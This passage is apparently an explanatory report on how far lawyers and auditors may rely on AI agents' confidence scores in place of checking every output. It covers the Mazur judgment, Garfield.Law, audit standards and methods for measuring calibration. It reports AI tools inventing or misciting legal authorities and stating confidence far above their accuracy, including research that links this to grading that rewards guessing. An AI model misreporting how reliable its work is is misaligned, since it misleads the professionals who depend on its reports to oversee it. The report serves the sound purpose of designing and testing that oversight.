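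On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026). The judges reasoned that "carrying on" litigation means directing and controlling the tasks and taking responsibility for them. If an employee issues a claim on behalf of a solicitor who remains responsible and has set up proper supervision, the solicitor is the one carrying on the litigation. The court noted that solicitors have long delegated work in this way, a practice the House of Lords had recognised as early as 1883.

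The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor must approve every such act in advance. Miller and Nelson (2026), in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others*, write that it later adopted the position of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the profession's regulator, that some acts might not need prior approval. Miller and Nelson acted for the winning side, but the judgment they quote is clear that the Act does not require as much prior approval as the two bodies wanted. Some work needs approval before anyone acts on it. For routine work, it may be enough for the solicitor to meet regularly with the employee and check a sample of their work. The court left the details to the regulators, and the Law Society's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) announced a revised practice note in April.

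The judgment therefore accepts both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop review, depending on the task. But it concerns employees, and it is unsettled whether the same reasoning covers AI agents. Even before the appeal, the Law Society had urged the SRA to clarify how *Mazur* applies to AI in litigation, according to the law firm CMS.

The argument for extending the court's reasoning to AI agents is that the court cared about who takes responsibility, not who performs the task. A solicitor who directs an agent and answers for its work looks much like one who directs a clerk. But a clerk can explain what she did, can lose her job for carelessness, and will often stop to ask when something looks odd, which makes it safer to check only a sample of her work. An agent may also repeat the same mistake in every claim of a certain kind, and a small sample could miss it if such claims are rare.

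One of the three judges in *Mazur* has taken a stricter line on AI. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture he gave in Sydney as head of civil justice in England and Wales, Vos (2026) says the first rule of using AI in the legal process is that nobody should use its work product without human checking. The lecture has no legal force, and Vos strongly favours the use of AI by lawyers. He also doubts that human checking will continue at large volumes. He predicts that a judge presented with 1,000 decisions will end up approving the machine's recommendations because of economic and time pressure. A partner with 1,000 draft letters would be under the same pressure.

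In the *Law Gazette*, Akber Datoo compares the lawyer in this position to a fuse, which is there to absorb the failure and doesn't direct the current. The comparison fits the partner in *Cork v Smith*, who answered for research he did not know a machine had done. It fits less well for a partner who has chosen what the agent may do and has evidence of how often it is wrong.

### What the SRA accepted from Garfield

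In 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose service consists of AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The supplier with the rejected invoice could upload the invoice and the contract, and Garfield would check whether the claim was within the time limit, draft a reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, and if necessary prepare the claim and the documents for trial.

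The SRA imposed or accepted several limits on Garfield. The system takes a step only after the client approves it, and it cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm had to supervise claims more closely during the launch.

The client, not a solicitor, must approve each step. A supplier, for example, can confirm that it delivered the goods in March and that the customer owes £4,200, but it can't be expected to notice that the letter cites the wrong procedural rule. The client's approval authorises the step and checks the facts, while checks on the law depend on how the firm built the system and on the solicitors who monitor it.

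Philip Young, Garfield's co-founder, said in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that he was initially reading every document from live claims and planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once satisfied. A firm with confidence scores might follow the same sequence, although neither Young nor the SRA has said that scores would determine the sample. The regulator also excluded case law, the most dangerous kind of output, so no score has to separate real cases from invented ones.

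After the first *Mazur* ruling, Young argued that the software cannot conduct litigation because it is not a "person" under the 2007 Act, as Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports. If he is right, the solicitors behind Garfield conduct the litigation, and the SRA decides how closely they must supervise the software. However, Garfield is weak evidence for what other firms may do, because it handles small, similar claims under one set of court rules and the SRA spent eight months examining it first.

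### How often legal AI is wrong

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It passed 500 decisions in late 2025. A large share of the cases involve people without a lawyer. Mason writes in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* (2026) that barely a week goes by in England and Wales without another judgment admonishing a lawyer or an unrepresented litigant.

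These counts show that the problem is common, but they do not give an error rate. They leave out false citations that went unnoticed and invented material that a lawyer removed before filing. No one knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

Penalties have become heavier. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama thought fines were not deterring anyone. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm, which had a policy against unapproved AI use and had acted reasonably. In *Cork v Smith*, by contrast, the High Court admonished the firm involved.

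The standard reference for an error rate is *Hallucination-Free?*, a study by Stanford and Yale researchers that appeared as a preprint in May 2024 and in a journal in 2025. The researchers put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest suppliers. Some were ordinary research queries, while others contained a false premise or concerned recently changed law. The tools search a legal database and base their answers on what they find, which the suppliers had promoted as a way to avoid invented cases.

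The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim. By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43%. Most of the tools' hallucinations were therefore different from the invented cases that get lawyers into trouble. A typical error might cite a real case for something the court never decided, and a lawyer who only confirmed that the case existed would miss it.

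Ask Practical Law AI's 17% hallucination rate makes the tool look more reliable than it is, because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. More than two in five of the remaining answers were hallucinations. Declining to answer is a crude form of escalation, and here a lawyer still could not trust the answers the tool did give.

The models behind these tools have changed since the study. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a newer comparison in October 2025. Three legal research tools and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall on about 200 research questions, while lawyers who answered the same questions scored 69%. Vals AI graded for accuracy, use of authorities and suitability for a client, so its scores cannot be converted into a hallucination rate. It also did not test the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products. The result suggests that a partner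 should compare the agent with the junior lawyer who would otherwise do the research, and who also makes mistakes. But a judge will not excuse a false citation in a court filing on the grounds that a junior lawyer might have made the same mistake.

### Where a confidence score could reduce checking

The partner's strictest duties concern court filings and citations, and a high score should not reduce the checking of these at all. Suppose a brief contains 30 citations and the agent gives each a perfectly calibrated score of 99%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one citation is wrong is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. At 99.9% each, the chance is still about 3%, so a firm filing 200 such briefs a year would file about six with at least one wrong citation.

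A lawyer can check directly whether a cited case exists within a minute or two, because each citation refers to a public document with a unique reference. CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd* recommends checking against the National Archives, official law reports and reputable databases, and keeping evidence of the check. A program can look up all 30 citations to confirm that the cases exist, without estimating anything. It takes longer to establish that a case supports the argument and that no later court has overruled it, because somebody has to read it. A score might help the lawyer decide which cases to read first, but he still has to read them all.

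**Advice to clients** does not normally go before a judge, and the Court of Appeal in *Mazur* recorded that giving it is unlikely to count as the conduct of litigation. That removes one restriction, but the partner still owes the supplier competent advice, and the supplier can sue him if it is negligent. Whether to sue the bank depends on how much the supplier can afford to lose and whether it wants the bank's business next year. A score on the agent's draft can't account for facts the supplier never mentioned. The score would also be hard to test, because most advice has no agreed correct answer and the firm may not learn for years how it turned out. The partner could use a low score on a paragraph as a reason to research that point himself, but a high score would not justify sending the letter unread, given the ABA committee's warning about professional judgement.

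**Contract review** offers the most room to reduce human review. If the bank bought another company, its lawyers might need to know which of 3,000 contracts the other party could cancel after a change of ownership. This question is narrow, and a lawyer can answer it for each contract by reading it. The ABA committee's example is very similar. The firm could have lawyers read every contract that the agent scores below the threshold and a random sample of those above it. It would want the client to agree in advance to this approach, a tolerable error rate, and a rule that a lawyer reads the hundred most valuable contracts regardless of score. Lawyers checking the high-scoring contracts would look for missed clauses, since an agent that has overlooked a cancellation right in an appendix may be very sure that the contract has none.

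**Document search** in litigation has allowed selective human reading for longer than any of the other tasks, and American courts have accepted machine-assisted document review since 2012. Rule 11 does not apply to the exchange of documents between the parties. Rule 26(g) does, and it requires a lawyer to sign after a reasonable inquiry, which does not have to include a person reading every email. If the agent scores 400,000 emails for relevance, the firm can set aside those that are very unlikely to matter and check a sample of them. The partner should treat emails between the supplier and its lawyers separately, because these are usually confidential by law. If the firm discloses one by mistake, a court may order the bank to return it, but the bank's lawyers may already have read it. He could reasonably require a lawyer to approve any email that might fall into this group before it leaves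 the firm.

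## Establishing what auditing standards require

The bank whose agent matches invoices to payments also publishes annual accounts, and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. The opinion offers reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, and a misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors have never had to read every invoice to give this assurance, so they might seem more willing than lawyers to let an agent's scores decide what a person reads.

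The engagement partner, who leads the audit, can give the audit opinion only if she has sufficient appropriate evidence for it. She is responsible for directing, supervising and reviewing the team's work. The team must document that work so that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can understand what they did, what they found and how they reached their conclusions.

The audit firm may use its own agent to compare the bank's invoices with the bank's payments, and the partner has to supervise that agent's work. She has to treat the output of the bank's invoice agent, which she doesn't supervise, as the bank's own information, and test either that output or the controls around it.

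If the bank's shares trade in the United States, the partner follows the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of companies listed there. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues its own version of the ISAs and inspects the most important audits.

### Supervising the audit firm's agent

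Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the partner and managers review the team's work to check that it was performed and documented, that each procedure achieved its objective, and that the results support the conclusions. Its predecessor, *Auditing Standard No. 10*, applied to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010, and the text still concerns the supervision of people. If an associate uses an AI agent to compare 5,000 invoices with payments, the manager reviews the comparison as the associate's work.

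The extent of supervision depends on the company's size and complexity, the work assigned, the risk of material misstatement, and each person's knowledge, skill and ability. An audit firm could argue that an agent's tested accuracy should count as an associate's ability does. A good record would then support lighter review of invoice matching, but it would be a much weaker reason for lighter review of an estimate of the bank's losses on doubtful loans, where the risk of misstatement is far higher. The comparison with an associate is also weaker because *AS 1201* calls for team members to bring significant problems and disagreements to their supervisors, and an agent will do this reliably only if the firm has built and tested a way for it to escalate them.

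The partner must always read enough of the documentation herself to determine that the significant judgements were appropriate and that the evidence supports the opinion. Help from managers doesn't reduce this responsibility. The team must also finish its review before the firm releases its report, so a check that finds errors afterwards, like the bank's Friday sample of payments, is too late.

ISA 220 (Revised), which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022, deals with technology more directly. It treats software as a resource and makes the partner responsible for determining that the team's resources are sufficient and appropriate. She must plan direction, supervision and review to suit those resources and the circumstances of the audit. The standard's explanatory material also lists automation bias as a threat to the auditor's judgement. The standard could allow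 a partner to read less of a well-tested agent's routine work, but she would have to justify doing so for each audit.

PCAOB staff have been more cautious. Their *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (July 2024) is based on conversations with audit firms and companies about generative AI. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI* quotes its statement that supervisors are expected to apply "the same level of diligence" whether or not generative AI assisted the work. The update therefore gives no support for reviewing an agent's work less closely than an associate's, though it presents staff views and is not a rule. WICPA's *PCAOB releases report on auditors and generative AI* (2024) reports that firms then used generative AI mainly for administration and research, so the update also predates most use of agents in audits.

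### The evidence an agent can produce

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires auditors to obtain enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. More of the same evidence cannot compensate for poor quality. An agent might read all 40,000 of the bank's invoices where an associate would have read 60, but if it misreads invoices in foreign currencies, reading more of them does not make the evidence more reliable.

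*AS 1105* lets auditors test every item, select specific items or take a sample. Under the standard, testing every item may be appropriate when, for example, an automated procedure works on the whole population. Sending the lowest-scoring matches to a person counts as selecting specific items, because the auditors choose those matches as especially likely to be wrong. The standard allows this but forbids auditors to project the results to the whole population.

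Suppose auditors examine the 400 payments with the lowest scores out of 40,000 and find 60 errors. They cannot conclude that 15% of all payments are wrong, and if they had found no errors, they could not have concluded that the other 39,600 were right. To draw any conclusion about those 39,600, they need a separate sample of them, some other procedure, or good grounds for accepting the agent's own reading as the test.

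Recent amendments to *AS 1105* apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they first affect the 2026 accounts. The PCAOB intended them to reduce the risk that auditors who analyse electronic data with software will give an opinion without enough evidence. The amendments also set out what auditors must do to evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company gives them electronically (Federal Register, 2024). When the bank passes on a supplier's electronic invoice, for example, the auditors must understand where it came from and how the bank handled it. They must also test either whether the bank changed it or the bank's controls over receiving and processing it. If the bank's agent extracts the amount from each invoice and discards the rest, the auditors need to know that before they rely on the extracted figure.

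The international evidence standard, ISA 500, similarly requires auditors to consider whether information is relevant and reliable and, where necessary, to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces. A draft revision issued for consultation in 2022 would have defined audit evidence as information to which the auditor has applied audit procedures. Under that definition, an agent's output would become evidence only after the auditors had applied procedures to it. The standard-setters later combined the revision with wider work on how auditors respond to risk, so a partner has to check which text applies to her audit.

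### How far the FRC accepts selective review

The UK regulator's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (FRC, 2026), published in March, describes in some detail how an audit firm might rely on an agent without a person checking every output. The guidance leaves the human auditor accountable and adds no requirements to the auditing standards. It is the first guidance on the subject from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

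Firms can gain confidence in a tool through its design, testing before release (which the FRC calls certification), staff training, and human review. More of one can justify less of another. For example, a lighter review of a tool's output may be appropriate if the tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from an AI tool than from another method if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a material misstatement.

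The guidance describes two hypothetical cases that reach different conclusions. In one, a tool summarises a company's board minutes to help auditors identify risks. The firm considers building a more complex system whose summaries might be good enough to replace reading the minutes, but decides that current models are too uncertain to deliver that quality consistently. The auditor therefore still reads the minutes and uses the tool mainly to help decide which parts to focus on.

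In the other case, a firm auditing revenue wants to find the contracts most likely to involve an accounting error. A language model extracts terms such as refunds and contingent payments, and evaluates those that need interpretation. The tool then calculates a risk score for each contract, and auditors test those that score above a threshold. By default, nobody checks whether the tool classified each contract correctly. The auditors check only whether the overall result fits what they know about the company.

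The risk score measures how likely a contract is to cause a revenue error, not how likely the model is to have misread it. To deal with misreading, the prompts instruct the model to ask for human judgement when it is not certain enough about a term. The firm tests beforehand whether the model escalates deliberately ambiguous contracts. This approach is very close to the proposal for the bank's invoice agent, although the FRC's example relies on an instruction to escalate and does not require a numerical confidence score.

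The danger is that the model will overlook, for example, a refund clause and show no uncertainty, so the contract gets a low risk score and no auditor reads it. The FRC recognises that models can sound confident when they are wrong, and it suggests that firms test specifically for overconfidence. It also wants auditors to watch for signs that the tool has ranked contracts badly, but they will mostly be reading the contracts it selected, so they will find it hard to notice a clause it overlooked in another. The case for selective review therefore depends heavily on the testing done before release. The risk is lower because the tool only chooses what auditors test, and other procedures may cover the same revenue.

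The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) illustrates how reviewing selected items can expose a problem among the others. In its hypothetical example, an audit team uses a tool to flag unusual accounting entries, which may be fraudulent. The team finds that some entries flagged for unusual amounts are correct, which makes it suspicious of similar entries that the tool treated as normal. It checks those and finds that the transactions were genuine but the company had described them wrongly. The team would have missed this mistake if it had only cleared the flagged entries one by one.

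### Documenting the agent's work and measuring its effect

An agent's intermediate steps can fill thousands of pages, and an experienced auditor would struggle to follow an audit file that contained them all. The same 2025 guidance lets a firm keep the technical material centrally, including records of how it chose and tested a model. The audit file then records the tool's purpose and version, its input data and prompts, why it was suitable and what the team did with the results. The team may need to document less if it has checked every output against its cited source, because the conclusion then depends less on the tool.

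A firm that uses confidence scores to reduce review cannot rely on that exception, because it has deliberately left some outputs unchecked. Its records would need to show another auditor the escalation threshold, the reasons for choosing it, the test results and how the team resolved each low-scoring item.

Audit firms have been better at testing automated tools before release than at tracking their effects afterwards. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined the UK's six largest audit firms and found that none formally measured how these tools affected audit quality. When firms did monitor tools, they mainly checked how many teams used the popular ones, often for licensing purposes. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates.

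The FRC collected this information in 2024, when generative AI at these firms was mostly limited to chatbots and similar aids, so the firms may have improved since. But the finding matters for any claim that an agent has a good record, because a firm can know that 300 teams use a tool without knowing how many errors those teams missed because they trusted it.

In the United States, the PCAOB's standard QC 1000 should put more pressure on audit firms to find out whether their quality control works. It requires each firm to identify risks to the quality of its audits, respond to them, and evaluate its quality control system every year. The PCAOB postponed the standard by a year to 15 December 2026 (PCAOB, 2025) and kept that date when it adopted amendments in September 2026, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (PCAOB, 2026).

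Under one of those amendments, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit would have to look for similar deficiencies in others only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. A deficiency caused by an agent overlooking credit notes could easily meet that test, and the firm may have used the same version of the agent on hundreds of audits. The firm would then need to know which audits used that version and what people checked in each one.

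### When a company's agent prepares or reviews the accounts

A company's own review of its figures has a different legal role from the auditor's review. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of US-listed companies to assess internal control over financial reporting each year. Auditors of the larger companies must also give an opinion on those controls under the PCAOB's standard AS 2201. A manager's review of the accounts is one of those controls, so these auditors test whether it works.

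Suppose the bank's financial controller compares what the bank owes its suppliers with a forecast every month, and investigates any difference above £50,000. The auditors want to know how precise this review is, meaning how small an error it would reliably catch. Precision depends on the £50,000 limit, how good the forecast is, and whether the controller compares totals or individual suppliers, because an overstatement for one supplier can cancel an understatement for another in the total. PCAOB staff wrote in 2013 that checking whether a reviewer signed off gives little or no evidence that the review is effective. The auditors have to see which differences the controller investigated and how she resolved them.

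If an agent takes over the preparation, the controller still does the review but relies on a report the agent produced. The auditors need to test whether that report is complete and accurate, because the controller cannot question an invoice that is missing from it. The agent may also explain each difference, such as by attributing it to a late delivery that moved a cost into the next month. If the controller accepts the explanation without checking the delivery record, the agent has in effect reviewed its own work.

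If a company has an agent do the review instead of a person, it replaces one control with another. AS 2201 requires auditors to consider whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to perform it effectively. If an agent performs the control, auditors would need to test whether it finds errors, for example by giving it accounts with known mistakes, and whether a named employee has the authority to act on what it finds. They would also check who can change the model, its prompts and its access to data.

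Auditors often test a conventional automated control only a few times, because a fixed program that calculates interest correctly once will keep doing so until someone changes it. A language model may respond differently to two invoices that look alike to a person, and its supplier may update it. A few successful tests are therefore much weaker evidence of how it will perform for the rest of the year.

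If the controller reviews only entries with low confidence scores, the arrangement as a whole still has to be precise enough to catch material errors. Suppose the agent releases 20,000 routine entries, 0.7% of them are wrong, and the average error is £2,000. Even if all 140 errors went in the same direction, they would misstate the accounts by £280,000, which might be acceptable if the auditors consider £5 million material. But a single £6 million year-end estimate could be materially wrong by itself, so the controller should review it whatever its score. The bank also needs to introduce the control early enough before the year end for the auditors to see it working.

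### Whether a confidence score is audit evidence

Suppose the bank's agent gives its 40,000 matches an average score of 99.5%. If the scores are well calibrated, about 200 matches are wrong. If the scores are systematically too high and 2% of matches are wrong, that makes 800 errors. The auditors would see the same scores in both cases, so they can only tell which is true by checking matches against evidence the agent did not produce.

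*AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, which is broad enough to include an agent's uncertainty score. The score would be weak evidence, however, because it comes from inside the company and concerns the agent's own work. The standard treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence only from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

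Under the rule on inquiry, auditors may ask a company's employees whether a figure is right, but the answers alone do not provide enough evidence about a relevant aspect of the accounts or the effectiveness of a control. The rule does not literally apply to an agent, which isn't an employee, but an agent's score for its own work has much the same weakness as a clerk's assurance that she has checked everything.

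Auditors could reasonably give the confidence score more weight if they tested it first, just as they may rely on a company's scales to weigh its copper stock once they have checked them against a known weight. The FRC reasons along these lines when it treats the contract tool's performance in testing as a good guide to its performance in use. The evidence then comes from the test and the score together. The scores would need more testing than the scales, however, because their accuracy may vary with the type of invoice. Scores that are accurate for domestic invoices may be far too high for foreign ones, so the auditors would have to test them on each important type, and again after any significant change to the agent.

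To corroborate the scores, the auditors could pick a random sample of the matches the bank released and work out the correct answers themselves, without seeing the agent's answers or scores. They would use suppliers' original invoices, delivery records and, for larger amounts, confirmations that suppliers send directly to the auditors. They would also check suppliers' statements for invoices missing from the bank's records, because an invoice that never reached the agent has no score.

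A second AI model could check more matches than people can. The FRC suggests that different models may catch each other's mistakes because they have different capabilities and biases. Their agreement is weaker evidence when both rely on the same misleading document. If a fraudster has forged an invoice, both models may give the match a high score, and only a call to the real supplier or a missing delivery record would reveal the problem.

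A score from the audit firm's own agent gives the partner some information about the quality of her team's work, but no direct evidence of what the bank owes. After proper testing, she could use the score to help decide which of the agent's comparisons an associate should repeat. The evidence for the bank's debt to a supplier is still the invoice, the delivery record and the payment.

A low score may also oblige auditors to do more work. *AS 1105* requires an auditor who doubts the reliability of evidence to perform the procedures needed to resolve the doubt. If the firm treats a score below 80% as a sign that a match is unreliable, and the team relies on 300 such matches without investigating them, an inspector will find 300 unresolved doubts in the audit file.

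## Obtaining a confidence score from an agent and testing it

A bank can get a confidence score by asking the model for a number, calculating one from the model's output or internal workings, or having separate software check the model's work. These methods differ in cost and in the access they need, and a bank that rents its model from a supplier can't use all of them. They also differ in quality, which the bank has to measure before choosing one.

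### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose the invoice agent produces 1,000 matches, of which 50 are wrong. It gives 800 of the matches a confidence score of 98%, and 16 of those are wrong. It gives the other 200 a score of 83%, and 34 of those are wrong.

The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 784 of the 800 matches scored at 98% are correct, as are 166 of the 200 scored at 83%. But if the clerk reviews only the 200 matches with the lower score, the bank releases 16 of the 50 errors, or 32%. A score of 98% implies that 2% of those matches will be wrong, which is too many for a bank with a tolerable error rate of 0.5%.

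A different model that scores all 1,000 matches at 95% is perfectly calibrated too, but its scores don't help the clerk choose which 200 to review. She will find ten errors on average among any 200, and the bank will release the other 40.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) names expected calibration error as the most common measure of calibration. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the outputs into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct outputs, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

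ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |share correct − average score|

Both models above have a calibration error of zero. If only 752 of the 800 matches scored at 98% had been correct, that bin would have a gap of four points and the calibration error would be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result depends partly on how many bins the analyst chooses. Averaging can also hide errors. If scores are five points too low for domestic invoices and five too high for foreign ones, a bin with equal numbers of each shows no error.

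The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5 on average. The first example has 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs of one correct and one wrong match. The correct match scores higher in 26,656 of them and ties in 18,188, which gives an AUROC of about 0.75. The model that scores everything at 95% gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

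A risk-coverage curve is closer to what a manager needs. It plots the error rate among the outputs the bank releases (risk) against the share of outputs it releases (coverage). In the first example, releasing all 1,000 matches gives 100% coverage and 5% risk, while releasing only those scored at 98% gives 80% coverage and 2% risk. If the scores are useful, risk falls as the bank raises the escalation threshold. The manager looks for the highest coverage that keeps risk within the tolerable error rate. If that rate is 0.5%, no level of coverage in this example meets it, because the agent gives all 800 matches the same score and the bank can't use the scores to pick out a subset with fewer errors.

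Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If matches scored at 99% are correct only 90% of the time, the bank can relabel them as 90%. Standard methods such as Platt scaling and temperature scaling learn this kind of correction from outputs already known to be right or wrong, but they leave the ranking of outputs unchanged. In tests by Lin and colleagues, 25 agent runs with known results were usually enough to improve calibration, but adding more runs did not improve discrimination. A bank comparing methods of obtaining confidence scores should therefore look first at how well each one ranks outputs.

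### Scores from the model's own output

**A stated percentage** is the easiest score to obtain. An instruction in the prompt has the agent end each match with the probability, from 0 to 100, that the match is correct, and a program extracts the number. This adds a few words to each output and works with any model.

Confidence scores are often too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's but as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's own. Confidence also differed little between right and wrong answers. A bank might get better scores by asking the model about each match in a fresh conversation, as if a colleague had proposed it, but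 it would have to test whether this helps with invoices.

Models also become more overconfident as questions get harder, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), because they do not lower their stated confidence enough. On an easier set, where an answer could be off by up to 20 years and still count as correct, models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would therefore make some scores worse. Stated confidence followed accuracy more closely in models that reason at length before answering.

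Models also tend to round their confidence scores to the nearest 5%, as people do. This matters to a bank that wants an error rate of 0.5%, because scores of only 95% or 100% cannot separate matches that are 98% likely to be right from those that are 99.5% likely.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities a language model calculates for each possible next token, or short piece of text, as it writes. If the agent's answer is a payment number made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98, the probability of the whole answer is their product, about 94%. The calculation takes almost no computing power, but some suppliers do not make the probabilities available.

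Multiplying the token probabilities gives a long answer a low score even if the model was nearly certain of every token. With 100 tokens at 99% each, the score is 37%. Perplexity, a related measure, avoids this by averaging over the tokens. Neither measure directly estimates whether the answer is true. The model may split its probability between "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited", which lowers the score of a correct answer, or it may put nearly all its probability on the wrong company. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) therefore treats token uncertainty only as raw evidence, and uses past runs with known results to learn how it relates to success.

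The bank's choice of tokens also matters. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through 100 simulated household tasks (2,411 steps) and had another model judge whether each step was right. Token probabilities for the chosen action predicted those judgments with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for the reasoning that preceded it. For the invoice agent, that suggests scoring the tokens in the payment number and ignoring those in the explanation.

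Long reasoning can also distort an action's confidence score. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes agents that settle on a poor action early and become more confident in it as they keep reasoning. Presumably, the agents take the choice for granted in their later reasoning. An agent that stops reasoning once it has settled on an action may therefore give a more accurate score.

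A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false, and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as the confidence score. This requires one more pass through the model.

**Repeated sampling** measures how often an agent gives the same answer. The bank runs the agent on the same invoice ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If the agent chooses one payment in seven runs, another in two, and finds no match in one, the score for the first payment is 70%.

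Counting matching answers is harder when they are sentences, because "paid on 3 May" and "the payment went out on the third of May" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning, typically with a second model that checks whether each of two answers implies the other. If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is −Σ p ln p, and a higher number means more disagreement. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, while groups of seven, two and one give about 0.80.

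Ten samples cost ten times as much as one, and the bank would have to sample a payment decision without carrying it out, so that the agent doesn't send the payment ten times. Sampling also fails to detect mistakes that the model makes every time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three small models answer about 6,100 questions on company filings. He then took every question a model had got wrong and a random sample of those it had got right, and had the model answer each one eight more times. When all eight answers matched the original, the original was still wrong an estimated 15% to 23% of the time.

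### Scores from internal activations and separate checks

**Activations** are the numbers a model computes internally while it generates text. Wang ran each model on thousands of questions with known answers and recorded the activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers, averaged over the answer's tokens. He then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the answer was correct. Running the probe adds very little computation per answer.

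The bank would need access to the model's internals, which in practice means running an open model on its own machines. It would also need many labelled examples of its own work. When Wang applied a probe trained on one set of financial questions to another set, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. Even a probe on a model with random, untrained weights reached about 0.63, probably because surface features such as a question's length correlate with its difficulty. A bank should compare a probe's AUROC with that figure as well as with 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

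**A separate checking model** can judge the agent's match or work out its own match for comparison. The bank needs no special access but pays for at least one more run. The two models may make the same mistakes, so a check is more informative if it uses evidence that the agent did not. Ordinary software can test whether the amount appears on the scanned page, whether the net amount plus tax equals the total, and whether the bank account number passes its checksum.

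| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few words | Often too high, and rounded |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the supplier | Almost none | Depend on wording as well as truth |
| Repeated sampling | Text only | One run per sample | Misses errors the model makes every time |
| Activation probe | The model's internals | Almost none, after training on labelled examples | Transfers poorly to other tasks |
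| Separate checking model | Text only | At least one run of another model | May share the agent's errors |

### Training a model to report accurate confidence

Part of the overconfidence may come from how developers train and grade models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points if it guesses and zero if it doesn't answer, so developers who select for high scores get models that guess.

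"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence target and deducting points for wrong answers. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining to answer earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 90%.

Other training methods reward the stated percentage itself, using a penalty based on the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model's chance of being right is p and it states c, its expected penalty is:

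p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on c, so the model does best by stating c = p. If its real chance is 80%, its average penalty is 0.16 when it states 80% and 0.20 when it states 100%.

If developers use the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues prevented this by awarding a point for a correct answer and then subtracting the penalty. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states that probability as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. They reported better calibration without a loss of accuracy.

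The Brier score is less useful for choosing between finished products. The model that gives confidence scores of 98% and 83% has a Brier score of 0.044, and the one that gives every match 95% has 0.048. These Brier scores are close, but a clerk who reviews 200 matches would find 34 errors with the first model and about ten with the second.

### Why agents are harder to score

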